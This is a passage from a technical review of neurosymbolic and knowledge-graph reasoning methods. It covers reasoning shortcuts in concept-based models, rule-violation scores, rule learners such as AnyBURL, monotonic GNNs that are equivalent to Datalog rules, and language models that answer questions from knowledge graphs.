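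Bortolotti and colleagues point out that people can inspect and correct the generated rules. This is easier with a short Python program than with its compiled form, which has 129,648 clauses for one task.

### Measuring compliance

The percentages above count an answer as a failure if it breaks any rule, so they don't show which rules a model breaks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) proposes a more detailed measure, the Rule Violation Score. In its example, a database records that Alice is Daniel's sister, and two models predict whose wife she is. One answers Christopher and the other Daniel. Both are wrong, but only the second answer contradicts the rule that siblings can't marry each other.

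For rules without exceptions, the score is the number of contradictions that the predictions cause. For rules with exceptions, it is

(contradiction rate in the predictions) / (contradiction rate in the data)

If 1% of cases in the data contradict a rule and 3% of a model's predictions do, the score is 3. The rate in the data also helps check the rule itself. For example, the rule "if Y is X's son, then X is Y's father" failed in 46.7% of cases in a database of families, because X can also be the mother.

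Models with similar accuracy differed widely in how often they contradicted exceptionless rules. On a large database of general facts, AnyBURL, which predicts from explicit rules, and CompGCN, a neural network, each ranked the right answer in the top ten 51% of the time. AnyBURL averaged 1.1 contradictions per rule, while CompGCN averaged 47.7.

The score has weaknesses. Raw counts of contradictions depend on how often a rule applies, so they should be reported with the number of applicable cases. On one family rule, CompGCN had 1,160 contradictions in 4,626 cases, and a competing model had 35 in 3,158. By default, a rule counts as exceptionless if the data never contradict it, so a single mistaken record can change its status unless an expert intervenes. A score below 1 isn't always good, because the model may be missing real exceptions. Delplanque and colleagues also test each prediction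 separately against the known facts, so a model could predict that Alice is both the sister and the wife of the same man without penalty if the database recorded neither.

For a model with a hard constraint, the choice of rules matters more than the formula. An SPL never breaks the rule it contains, so testing it against that rule cannot show whether the rule is correct. Bortolotti and colleagues discovered the bad rule for road scenes only because they had the experts' rules to compare it with.

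## Whether a model's named concepts mean what they say

A model can apply a correct rule and still give a false reason for its answer. The usual argument for trusting a model that reasons over named concepts is that a fixed rule computes the answer from those concepts alone, so a person who reads the rule and the concepts' names knows why the model gave that answer.

This follows only if each concept turns on whenever the thing it names is present, and only then. A neurosymbolic model learns what its concepts mean during training, usually from the final answers alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. People tend to take the match between name and meaning for granted because in an ordinary program the programmer decides what each variable means.

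*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on reasoning shortcuts, in which a model's answers are accurate and comply with its rules but its concepts have the wrong meanings.

### 27 ways to obey one traffic rule

Their main example is a driving model that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. With two true-or-false concepts, there are four possible situations:

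| What is on the road | Correct answer | Concept outputs that lead to this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| A pedestrian | Stop | Pedestrian, red light or both |
| A red light | Stop | Pedestrian, red light or both |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian, red light or both |

Suppose the network always gives the same concept outputs in the same situation. The first row allows one choice of outputs and each of the other three rows allows three, so there are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to map the real situations to concept outputs and still get every answer right. Only one of these is intended, and in one of the other 26, "red light" turns on for both pedestrians and red lights, while "pedestrian" never turns on. More data can't expose the mistake, because the count already assumes that training covers all four situations.

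In general, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the number of answer-preserving remappings by Mᴹ, so the number grows quickly. If the model also has a "green light" concept and may go only when that concept is on and the other two are off, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and 7⁷ = 823,543 remappings preserve every answer.

A shortcut doesn't reduce accuracy while the car keeps its original rule. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation may wrongly cite a red light. Marconato and colleagues also imagine moving the network to an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency. If the network mistakes pedestrians for red lights, the ambulance will drive on with people in the road. Formal verification offers little protection, because a proof that the car stops whenever the "pedestrian" concept is active doesn't cover pedestrians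 who fail to activate it.

Only the intended mapping gives the correct answers if the model predicts each concept from its own part of the image, with the pedestrian detector receiving only the road and the red-light detector only the signal. With no pedestrian or red light, the answer "go" requires both concepts to be off. If a pedestrian then appears, the signal looks the same, so "red light" stays off and "pedestrian" must turn on to give "stop". By the same argument, "red light" must turn on when the light is red and the road is empty.

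This solution requires a way to divide up the image. Driving datasets rarely mark where each object is, and a program that finds the objects makes its own mistakes. Separate detectors also don't work for every rule. The bank that flags a loan file when exactly one of two records lists a debt could use a separate detector for each record. If both detectors turned on for "no debt" instead of "debt", the bank would still flag the right files.

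### Where shortcuts come from

Marconato and colleagues calculate the number of shortcuts for a task by counting the remappings the network could learn that give the right answer in every situation in the data, then subtracting one for the intended mapping.

Whether shortcuts are possible depends partly on the rule. If the driving model had to output 2 × pedestrian + red light, each combination of concepts would give its own number, from 0 to 3, so there would be no shortcuts.

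Whether a concept matches its name also depends on the training data. Suppose a model learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the meaning of 5, and therefore of 4. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes the meaning of 3, and therefore of 2.

The loss also affects which shortcuts a model is likely to learn. Another shortcut that satisfies the original two sums is to read both 2 and 5 as 4, 3 as 1, and 4 as 5. Adding a penalty for failing to redraw the input from the concepts would discourage this, because "4" would have to stand for two different shapes. The penalty would not discourage the earlier shortcut, which gives each digit its own name.

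The last factor is the family of mappings that the network can learn, which separate detectors make smaller.

Yang and colleagues proved in 2024 that a network with no restrictions can give correct answers and still get the concepts wrong. Their theorem uses knowledge complexity, the number of concept combinations that an answer rules out, averaged over the answers in the data. In the two-concept driving task, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the average is 2 if half the answers are "stop". The maximum is 3, which would mean that every answer left just one combination. Whenever the average is below the maximum, some network has perfect answers but an unlimited concept loss, because it assigns full probability to the wrong concepts. The theorem does not show that training will find such a network.

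Restricting the network can restore a guarantee that accurate answers lead to accurate concepts. Wang and colleagues found that this holds if one network reads each part of the input separately, such as each digit in an addition, and the answer reveals the concept whenever all the parts share the same one. Addition meets the second condition because adding two equal digits gives a different sum for each digit (0, 2, 4 and so on), but XOR doesn't because two equal inputs always give 0. The training data must also include equal pairs, so training on only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 isn't enough.

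### Searching for other meanings before training

Takemura and colleagues treat the problem as a puzzle that a program can solve before training. The unknowns are the labels of the network's outputs, and the rules constrain them. If exactly one assignment of labels satisfies the rules, there are no shortcuts. Most of their analysis assumes that each output has a different label.

An obvious check is to swap two labels and see whether the constraints still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. But passing this check for every pair is not enough. Suppose three outputs carry the labels 0, 1 and 2. The second must be one more than the first and the third one more than the second, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Three assignments fit:

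- 0, 1, 2 (intended)
- 1, 2, 0
- 2, 0, 1

Swapping any two labels breaks a constraint, but rotating all three breaks none. A constraint graph links two outputs if they appear in the same constraint. When the graph is in separate pieces, labels can often be rearranged within one piece without affecting the others. This example shows that even a connected graph can allow shortcuts, in this case two. Telling the model the correct label for any one output would remove both.

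Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, like Wurm's problem of checking rules. Yet among the eight benchmarks, their program took about half a second on each of the largest. Requiring a different label for each output left no shortcuts on two of the benchmarks. On BDD-OIA, a benchmark of real dashcam images with 21 concepts, the search stopped at its limit of 10,000 alternatives. That search used only a few artificial examples, so the real data may rule out many of these alternatives.

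They also tried to remove shortcuts by fixing the label of one output at a time. BDD-OIA needed all 21 of its outputs fixed. On a similar driving benchmark, also with 21 outputs, the procedure failed within 100 rounds. This is hard to explain, because fixing all 21 labels should leave nothing to vary.

### What trained models learned

Experiments show that models do learn unintended solutions. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* returns to Li and colleagues' test with unlabelled 6s and a rule that links them to upside-down 9s. Two measurements on test images of 6s separate obeying the rule from learning the digit:

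| Method | Upside-down 6s not classified as 9 | 6s classified as 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no rule | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Semantic loss | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| NeurASP | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Variational learning | 96.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Matrix method | 77.7% | 92.3% |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0% | 97.7% |

NeurASP combines networks with answer set programming, DeepStochLog uses probabilistic grammars, and the matrix method is the study's own. Four methods almost always avoided the forbidden 9 but did not recognise a single 6. Variational learning, Li and colleagues' own method, had succeeded on their version of the test. The study does not explain the difference.

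These networks avoided the rule's condition. A second experiment tested whether networks learn wrong meanings for digits, using the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two sums determine the meanings of 0 and 1. But a network limited to the digits 0 to 4 can satisfy the other two sums by reading 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Either shortcut gets every 0 and 1 right and every other digit wrong, which gives an accuracy of 41.2% on the standard test images of these digits. NeurASP and the matrix method both scored 41.1%.

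Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 removes both shortcuts. NeurASP's accuracy rose to 97.4% and the matrix method's to 68.3%. With two more sums, both scored over 99%.

Other methods did not benefit. Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1%, the score for calling every image a 0, and DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2%. Neither result fits the definition of a shortcut, though the study counts both as shortcuts. Calling every image a 0 gets most of the sums wrong, and DeepProbLog's score is too low for a network that recognises 0s, as it must to satisfy 0 + 0 = 0. These look like failures of training, which can happen whether or not a task has shortcuts.

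### One labelled image per concept

A few labelled examples can go a long way if the network has to use them for every prediction. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have the network convert each image into a list of numbers, which serves as a position in space. The average position of a concept's labelled images is its prototype. For a new image whose squared distance from the prototype of concept c is d(c), the probability of c is

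p(c) = e^(−d(c)) / (sum of e^(−d) over all the competing concepts)

If the squared distances from three prototypes are 1, 2 and 4, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. When a rule corrects the network, the size of each correction depends partly on how close the image is to each prototype. The network is therefore unlikely to classify an image that looks like the labelled 3 as a 4 just because a 4 would also satisfy a sum.

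These are the F1 scores for DeepProbLog's concepts with and without prototypes:

| Task | Labelled images | Without prototypes | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with few digit combinations | 1 per concept | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 1 per concept | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Real driving images (BDD-OIA) | 126 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The prototypes helped more than the labels alone did. On the sums, pretraining DeepProbLog on the same labelled images and over 150 altered copies gave an F1 of only 0.55. But every concept needs a labelled example. On the coloured shapes, leaving one concept unlabelled lowered F1 from 0.94 to 0.65, and leaving two unlabelled lowered it to 0.42.

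Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled image per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every image, provided that images of the same concept cluster around the same prototype. Handwritten digits cluster well this way, but street scenes probably don't, and the improvement on the street-scene dataset BDD-OIA was about as large as the variation between runs.

### What the other remedies cost

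Marconato and colleagues compare many ways to prevent shortcuts. The cheaper ones tend to leave more shortcuts in place:

| Remedy | What it requires | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | People to label them | Unlabelled combinations can still have shortcuts |
| Train on a second task | A second set of answers | A shortcut may fit both tasks |
| Add rules | An expert who can find the ambiguity | Some rules, such as addition, can't change |
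| Separate the objects | A way to locate each object | Some rules, such as XOR, stay ambiguous |
| Redraw the input from the concepts | An extra network | Concepts can still exchange names |
| Reward a varied use of concepts | Very little | There is no guarantee of correct meanings |

Direct labels for the concepts are the most reliable remedy, but a flexible network could learn the labelled combinations correctly and get the rest wrong. Twenty-one true-or-false concepts have about 2.1 million possible combinations. Large pretrained models can supply labels cheaply, but they sometimes mislabel even basic concepts.

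A second task must be chosen carefully. If a network is trained on the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, also asking for the products, 20 and 6, still lets it read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, although Marconato and colleagues, who suggest this task, write that only the intended mapping remains. Asking which digit is larger would rule out that swap, but if this question replaced the product, the network could still read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. Asking for the sum, the product and the larger digit together leaves only the intended mapping.

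Three simple remedies did badly on their own in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments with sums. DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.07 when the network had to reconstruct its input, 0.01 with a reward for varied concepts, and 0.01 when every 4 and 9 was labelled. Combining all three raised it to 0.98, but the same combination reached only 0.35 with the semantic loss in place of DeepProbLog.

### Models that can doubt their concepts

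If some shortcuts remain, a model could at least assign uncertain probabilities to the concepts they affect. Many neurosymbolic models can't represent this kind of uncertainty because they assume the concepts are independent and, like the semantic loss, multiply their separate probabilities.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, explain the problem with a traffic light whose red and green lamps can't both be on. The probability of breaking this rule is p(red) × p(green), which is zero only if one of the two is zero. To satisfy the rule completely, the model must therefore be certain that a particular lamp is off, even if the image gives no evidence about which one. A model that thinks "only red" and "only green" are equally likely would need to give each a probability of 50%. Independent outputs of 0.5 instead give 25%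 to each, 25% to both lamps and 25% to neither.

They prove that, for every rule, an independent model reaches the lowest possible semantic loss only if the concepts it is certain about guarantee the rule by themselves. In the driving task, an image labelled "stop" pushes the model towards certainty about a pedestrian or a red light, although the label doesn't reveal which is there. High confidence in a concept is therefore poor evidence that its name is right.

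A method called bears addresses this problem by training several networks, usually five to ten, to give the right answers while disagreeing about the concepts as much as possible. One may mistake pedestrians for red lights, and another may do the reverse. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence in both concepts but high confidence in green lights, where the networks agree. Training several networks takes more computation, but it needs no concept labels. NeSyDM, a newer method, uses a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones.

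Neither method corrects a concept's meaning. But if people can label only a few concepts, they can start with the most uncertain ones, and Marconato and colleagues report that this works better than relying on an ordinary model's confidence. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

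Concept bottleneck models also base every prediction on named concepts, but they learn even the last step from data, usually as a weighted sum of the concepts. People often train them with concept labels, and can correct a concept's value by hand to see how the answer changes.

Because the last step is learned, it can be wrong even if the concepts are right. Marconato and colleagues describe a task in which a model must decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, but the training data never pair an even first digit with an odd second one. Suppose the model correctly outputs 1 for each odd digit and 0 for each even one. If the last step subtracts the second output from the first, it gives the right answer for every training pair (1 for an odd sum, 0 for an even one), but it gives −1 instead of 1 when an even digit is followed by an odd one.

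Another problem is leakage, in which a concept's output carries information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose a bank's model outputs a number for "unstable income", and the last step refuses a loan if the number is above 0.75:

| Applicant | Output for "unstable income" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Stable income | 0.1 | Approve |
| Unstable income, low debt | 0.6 | Approve |
| Unstable income, high debt | 0.9 | Refuse |

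With a cut-off of 0.5, the concept is right for all three applicants, so a check against labels would show no errors. But the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 reflects debt, which is not one of the model's concepts. The bank would give unstable income as its reason for refusing, although it lends to others whose income is just as unstable.

Leakage also makes manual corrections unreliable. If a loan officer confirms that the second applicant's income is unstable and sets the concept's output to 1, the approval becomes a refusal, even though the model had already classified the income correctly.

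The bank can test for this kind of leakage by rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before the last step. If the decisions change, they depended on more than whether each concept was true. The bank could also train the last step separately on the true concept labels, so that this step never learns to use the values in between. Either change would remove the information about debt and might make the model less accurate, unless the bank adds "high debt" as a concept.

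## Knowledge graphs that explain predicted facts

The concepts in a neurosymbolic model get their meanings from training, so their names can mislead. In a knowledge graph, people have already named the entities and relations, and a reader can look up any triple in a model's explanation.

Knowledge graphs are incomplete. A graph might contain (Ana, born in, Kraków) and (Kraków, located in, Poland) but nothing about Ana's citizenship. Link prediction means filling such gaps. For the question (Ana, citizen of, ?), a model scores and ranks the entities in the graph. To test a model, researchers hide some known triples and check where the hidden answers rank. Hits@10 is the share of questions for which the hidden answer is in the top ten, and hits@1 is the share for which it comes first.

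### Scores from positions in space

Embedding methods give every entity and relation a vector. TransE, a method from 2013, treats entities as points and relations as movements between them. If a triple is true, the head (its first entity) plus the relation should land near the tail (its last entity). Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, give the score as

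score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, so 0 is a perfect fit. Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, Ana is at (1, 2) and "citizen of" is (3, 1). Their sum is (4, 3).

| Candidate | Position | Distance from (4, 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (4.3, 3.4) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Germany | (4.6, 3.8) | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| France | (7, 7) | 5.0 | −5.0 |

TransE ranks Poland first because Poland is closest, but this gives Ana no reason she could check. The individual coordinates have no meaning, and moving every entity by the same amount would leave all the scores unchanged. Ana's position also depends on every triple about her in the training data, and the score doesn't show whether her birthplace, employer or language determined that position.

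The vectors can still contain something like a rule. For example, "born in" could be (1, 3), "located in" (2, −2) and "citizen of" their sum, (3, 1). If the triples linking a person to a city and that city to a country fit the first two vectors perfectly, the person and the country fit the third. But real triples rarely fit perfectly, and if each of the first two misses by 0.5, the third can miss by 1. Other pairs of relations may also add up to nearly the same vector by accident.

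### Rules that follow paths

A path rule states the pattern openly:

born in(X, A) ∧ located in(A, Y) → citizen of(X, Y)

The variables X, A and Y can stand for any entities. For Ana, the rule explains the prediction with a path from her to Kraków to Poland.

Rule learners judge a rule by how often it agrees with the graph. Suppose 1,000 pairs of a person and a country satisfy the conditions, with one pair per person:

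| Citizenship in the graph | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The country of birth | 600 |
| Only another country | 100 |
| None | 300 |

Support is the number of predictions that the graph confirms, which is 600. Confidence is support divided by the number of pairs that satisfy the conditions, or 600/1,000 = 0.6.

This calculation counts the rule's predictions for all 300 people with no recorded citizenship as errors, although many of these people may be citizens of the country where they were born. Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026), in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, describe an alternative, PCA confidence, which ignores people with no recorded citizenship and assumes that the graph lists every citizenship of everyone else. The rule's PCA confidence is therefore 600/(600 + 100) = 0.86. The assumption fails for people with two citizenships if the graph lists only one.

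### Finding rules by sampling

AnyBURL, which Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Anytime Bottom-Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, finds path rules through random walks:

1. It picks a triple, such as (Ed, speaks, Dutch).
2. It walks along other triples from one end. It might go from Ed to the Netherlands, where he lives, and then to Dutch, the official language there.
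3. It replaces the entities with variables, which gives "X lives in A, and A has official language Y → X speaks Y".
4. It estimates the rule's confidence from a sample of cases and keeps the rule if it makes enough correct predictions.

If the walk doesn't return to the original triple, AnyBURL makes rules that name particular entities, such as "X lives in Germany → X speaks German". These can be more reliable than the general rule, and this one works even if the graph doesn't list Germany's official language.

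A rule can have a misleadingly high confidence if two of its variables can stand for the same entity. Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime bottom-up rule learning for large-scale knowledge graph completion*, discuss the rule "X and B have the same son, and B is the spouse of Y → X is married to Y". If X and B can be the same person, the rule mostly repeats that spouses are married. AnyBURL therefore requires different variables to stand for different entities.

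Sampling can also distort a rule's estimated confidence. An older version of AnyBURL explored one branch of the graph thoroughly before trying another. If it reached an entity with very many links, such as "female", it could fill its sample with women and use that sample to estimate the confidence of a rule about all people. The newer version starts a new random path for each case.

### Learning rules by gradient descent

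Neural LP, which Yang, Yang and Cohen introduced in 2017, learns weights for path rules instead of counting cases. It stores each relation as a matrix with a row and a column for every entity. An entry is 1 if the relation links the row's entity to the column's entity, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by a matrix follows one link, so multiplying by two matrices in turn follows a two-step path.

Gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice between relations, so Neural LP uses a weighted mix of all of them at each step. To predict citizenship, it might give "born in" a weight of 0.7 at the first step and "located in" a weight of 0.8 at the second. Ana's path through Kraków then adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to Poland's score. Training raises the weights of relations that lead to correct answers, and a person can read each product of weights as the weight of a rule.

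However, mixing the relations separately at each step can create incorrect rules. A person's brother-in-law or sister-in-law can be a spouse's sibling or a sibling's spouse. To find both, the model must give weight to "spouse" and "sibling" at both steps. If all these weights are 0.5, each correct path has a weight of 0.25, but so does "sibling's sibling", which leads to the wrong people. Changing the weights can't fully solve this, because the product of the two correct paths' weights always equals the product of the weights of "sibling's sibling" and "spouse's spouse". DRUM, a later system, reduces the problem by adding up several sets of mixtures.

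Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, point out that a model's predictions can differ from those of the rules extracted from it. For example, if a model needs a score of 0.5 to predict a fact, two paths with weights of 0.3 each can together produce a prediction that neither path's rule would make alone.

### Accuracy compared with embeddings

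Path rules seem to lose little accuracy. In Delplanque and colleagues' comparison on general facts, AnyBURL was as accurate as CompGCN, which learns embeddings. Meilicke and colleagues cite an independent evaluation in which AnyBURL performed as well as the best models of the previous five years. In their own tests on four large graphs, AnyBURL beat the leading embedding methods on the two largest, one of which was Freebase, with about 86 million entities and over 300 million triples.

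Scores depend heavily on the benchmark. According to the University of Mannheim's *AnyBURL* page, the current version has a hits@10 of 96.2% on WN18, a graph of relations between English words, but 57.9% on WN18RR. Researchers made WN18RR by removing relations from WN18 that merely reversed others, because a model could answer many test questions by reversing a training triple.

Access to extra data can also make a comparison unfair. One AnyBURL release used validation data, which researchers set aside for tuning, to learn what would work on the test questions. It scored 27.3% hits@1 on another benchmark, FB15k-237, while the next release, which did not use validation data this way, scored 24.5%. The developers mark the higher result in red and leave open whether this use of the data is fair.

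Rules also apply to entities that join the graph after training. Most traditional embedding methods can't handle these, as *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) notes, because a new entity has no vector. But a person can follow the rule behind one prediction and still not understand the model as a whole, because the full rule set may be too large to read. Eiter and colleagues write that rule learners often produce millions of rules, which no expert could realistically review.

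### Graph neural networks that are equivalent to rules

A graph neural network (GNN) computes an entity's vector from the entities around it. *Knowledge Graphs Meet Graph Neural Networks* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic step, in which each entity combines its neighbours' vectors using learned weights. With two layers, information can travel two links. GNNs can handle new entities, but the arithmetic behind their predictions is usually no easier to interpret than in other networks.

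Tena Cucala and colleagues found a class of GNNs that they can translate exactly into Datalog, a language of if-then rules with variables. These monotonic GNNs meet three conditions:

- All weights are zero or positive, though the biases can be negative.
- For each type of link, the network takes the largest value among the neighbours, not their sum or average.
- The functions that produce each layer's values and the final yes-or-no answer never decrease when their inputs increase.

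Suppose a one-layer network predicts that a loan applicant is high risk if this sum is positive:

2 × (applicant in debt) + 3 × (largest "insolvent" value among employers) − 4

An applicant who is in debt and works for an insolvent firm gets 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, so the network predicts high risk. Debt alone gives −2 and an insolvent employer alone gives −1. The network is therefore equivalent to the rule

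in debt(X) ∧ employed by(X, Y) ∧ insolvent(Y) → high risk(X)

The conditions ensure that the rule has no exceptions. If "owns a home" had a weight of −2, a homeowner's sum would fall to −1 and the rule would fail. With no negative weights, adding facts can never remove a prediction. If the network added neighbours' values, two insolvent employers would contribute 6, enough to predict high risk without any debt. A rule for that case must require two different employers, which ordinary Datalog can't express. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) later extended the translation to sums by allowing rules to require that two entities differ.

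These properties also make a rule easy to check. An engineer builds a tiny graph that contains only the rule's conditions, such as one applicant in debt and one insolvent employer, and runs the network on it once. If the network predicts high risk, it will do so in every graph that contains this pattern. The check is therefore fast, even though Wurm showed that checking rules on ReLU networks is computationally hard in general.

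The number of rules to check is finite because a network with two layers can't use facts more than two links away, and taking the largest value means only one neighbour matters for each feature and type of link. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that, together, the rules that pass the check give exactly the same predictions as the network on every graph. For any prediction, they can construct a rule that derives it, though they leave open whether it is the shortest such rule.

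This is 100% fidelity on all possible inputs, but two networks that compute differently can have the same rules, as networks A and B do.

### What exact rules cost

Tena Cucala and colleagues compared their network with AnyBURL and DRUM on 12 benchmarks, four from each of three graphs. Half of the test triples were true and half were random false ones. Averaging the four published results for each graph gives:

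| Graph | AnyBURL accuracy | DRUM accuracy | Monotonic GNN accuracy | True facts the GNN found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 70.3% | 68.2% | 67.8% | 35.9% |
| NELL-995 | 77.5% | 63.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% |
| WN18RR | 81.7% | 82.2% | 76.2% | 52.5% |

On every benchmark, at least 96% of the facts the monotonic GNN predicted were true, although the false triples in the test were random, and these are often easy to reject. The model missed many true facts because it can only predict a link between two entities that are already directly linked by another triple. On one WN18RR benchmark, it found 28.3% of the true facts, but 98.9% when the researchers tested only pairs that already had a link.

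This restriction rules out the citizenship rule, since no triple links Ana directly to Poland. It also rules out transitive rules, such as "if A is part of B and B is part of C, then A is part of C". Because adding facts can't remove a prediction, the network also can't learn the rule "a person is a citizen of their country of birth unless they have renounced that citizenship".

Morris and colleagues remove the restriction on pairs by adding a scoring function that compares the vectors of any two entities. But each vector summarises only its own entity's surroundings. Ana's vector can record that she was born somewhere, and Poland's that some city is located there, but the scoring function can't tell whether it is the same city. Morris and colleagues prove that a monotonic GNN of this kind that takes the largest neighbouring value can follow a rule like the citizenship rule only if it also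 follows a looser one, such as

born in(X, A) ∧ located in(B, Y) → citizen of(X, Y)

That would make Ana a citizen of every country with a city in the graph.

On benchmarks with rules built into the data, most of the monotonic models were a few points less accurate than unrestricted ones. On the other benchmarks they were often more accurate, in one case by 91% to 59%. Part of that gap may come from the cut-off for accepting a prediction, because the unrestricted model accepted far too many false triples.

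A rule is sound for a model if the model predicts everything that the rule derives. Such a rule describes the model correctly, but it may still be wrong about the world. On a benchmark from NELL-995, one type of monotonic model was right only 53% of the time because it accepted nearly every triple. As a result, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound for it, although most of them are unreliable as descriptions of the world.

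Unrestricted GNNs are harder to explain with sound rules. *Relational graph convolutional networks do not learn sound rules* gives methods for extracting sound rules from R-GCN, one of the most popular GNNs for knowledge graphs, and for proving that certain other rules are unsound for it.

### When several rules support the same fact

A prediction can have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose three rules predict that Ana is a Polish citizen:

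| Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|
| She was born in a Polish city | 0.60 |
| Her husband is a Polish citizen | 0.55 |
| She speaks Polish | 0.50 |

By default, AnyBURL uses the highest rule confidence as the score, so Poland scores 0.60 and the birthplace rule correctly explains that score. But without Ana's birthplace, the score would fall only to 0.55 and Poland might still rank first, so her birthplace may not be necessary for the answer.

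AnyBURL can also combine the rules with the noisy-or formula, which treats them as independent evidence. The score is then 1 − 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.91. An explanation that cited only the birthplace would leave out most of the reason for this high score. The score is too high if the rules overlap, for example if Ana speaks Polish because she was born in Poland.

The Mannheim page also offers AnyBURL as a way to explain another model's predictions, where the problem is worse. In its example, a model predicts that one verb belongs to the same group as another. AnyBURL finds the reverse triple in the training data and a rule that this relation works in both directions, which held in 533 of 572 cases (a confidence of 0.93). The page describes this as "probably" the reason for the prediction. If the prediction came from an embedding, the rule is only a guess about how the embedding produced it.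 An engineer could test the guess by deleting the reverse triple, retraining the embedding and checking whether the prediction's rank falls.

### When a rule depends on missing facts

A rule may seem reliable only because the graph omits its exceptions. In the citizenship example, 100 people had only another country's citizenship on record. If the graph's editors had never entered those records, the rule's PCA confidence would be 600/600 = 1, and the rule would appear to have no exceptions. Adding the 100 records would lower the confidence to 0.86, although no one's citizenship had changed.

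Standard confidence is a more cautious measure. Meilicke and colleagues call it a lower bound on the real probability that a prediction is correct, because some of the missing facts are true. But this bound applies to all the rule's predictions together, including the 600 already in the graph, and the rule is useful only for the other 400. Suppose the editors took most citizenships from national registers, which list the country's own citizens, and only 60 of the 400 people are citizens of their country of birth. The rule would then be right for 66% of all 1,000 predictions, but for only 15% of the 400 new ones.

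The path would still be a faithful explanation of such a prediction, because AnyBURL derived it from the person's birthplace. Every triple on the path could also be true. To discover that the rule is unreliable, someone would have to look up the citizenship of a sample of the 400 people in a source outside the graph.

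## Language models that answer from knowledge graphs

AnyBURL and similar systems answer questions already written as triples. Most people ask in ordinary language, and a language model can answer many of their questions from what its weights retain of its training data. Connecting the model to a knowledge graph can supply facts it lacks, along with a path through the graph that a reader can check. But if the model could have answered without the graph, its answer may not depend on the path it displays.

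A correct answer doesn't show whether a language model used the knowledge graph. *GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-step question, "What is the currency of the country whose capital is Paris?" A graph can supply the triples (Paris, capital of, France) and (France, currency, euro), but the model may already know both facts and answer "euro" without the graph.

### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

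Early methods trained the graph's facts into the model's weights. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) lists ERNIE (2019) and KEPLER (2021) among the models that learned entities and relations during pretraining. Such a model might answer "euro" when asked about France's currency, but it can't show a path through the graph to that answer because its knowledge of France is spread across its weights. Changing a fact also requires more training.

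*The Graph Language* (Pirrò, 2026) describes a newer design that leaves the language model unchanged and trains a second network to convert the relevant part of a graph into vectors, which the language model receives in place of words. A classifier then picks the answer from the entities in that part of the graph, so the answer is always a real entity. However, people can't read the vectors as an explanation of the answer.

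Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), a method from 2024, keeps the facts as text:

1. A fine-tuned language model plans a chain of relations, such as "capital of → currency", without naming the entities in between.
2. A program starts at Paris and follows the chain through the graph, which gives the path Paris → France → euro.
3. A language model receives the question and the retrieved path, and writes the answer.

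The plan can be wrong even if the program follows it correctly. For example, the chain "capital of → official language" also exists in the graph and leads to French. Liu and colleagues add that the retrieved path is only part of the prompt, so the model can still write an answer that the path doesn't support.

### Searching one step at a time

Think-on-Graph (ToG), also from 2024, needs no training. Starting from Paris, the model scores relations such as "capital of", "mayor" and "twinned with", and keeps at most three. It then scores the entities they lead to and again keeps at most three. If the model rates the facts as sufficient, it answers. Otherwise it takes another step, which can lead from France to the euro.

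Keeping three candidates is enough for Paris but not for entities with many links. Liu and colleagues give the example of finding American directors who have worked with a winner of the Oscar for best actor. Their graph has 97 winners, so a search that keeps only three misses every director who worked only with the other 94. Some entities in Freebase also have a code instead of a readable name, so the model has nothing to base its choice on.

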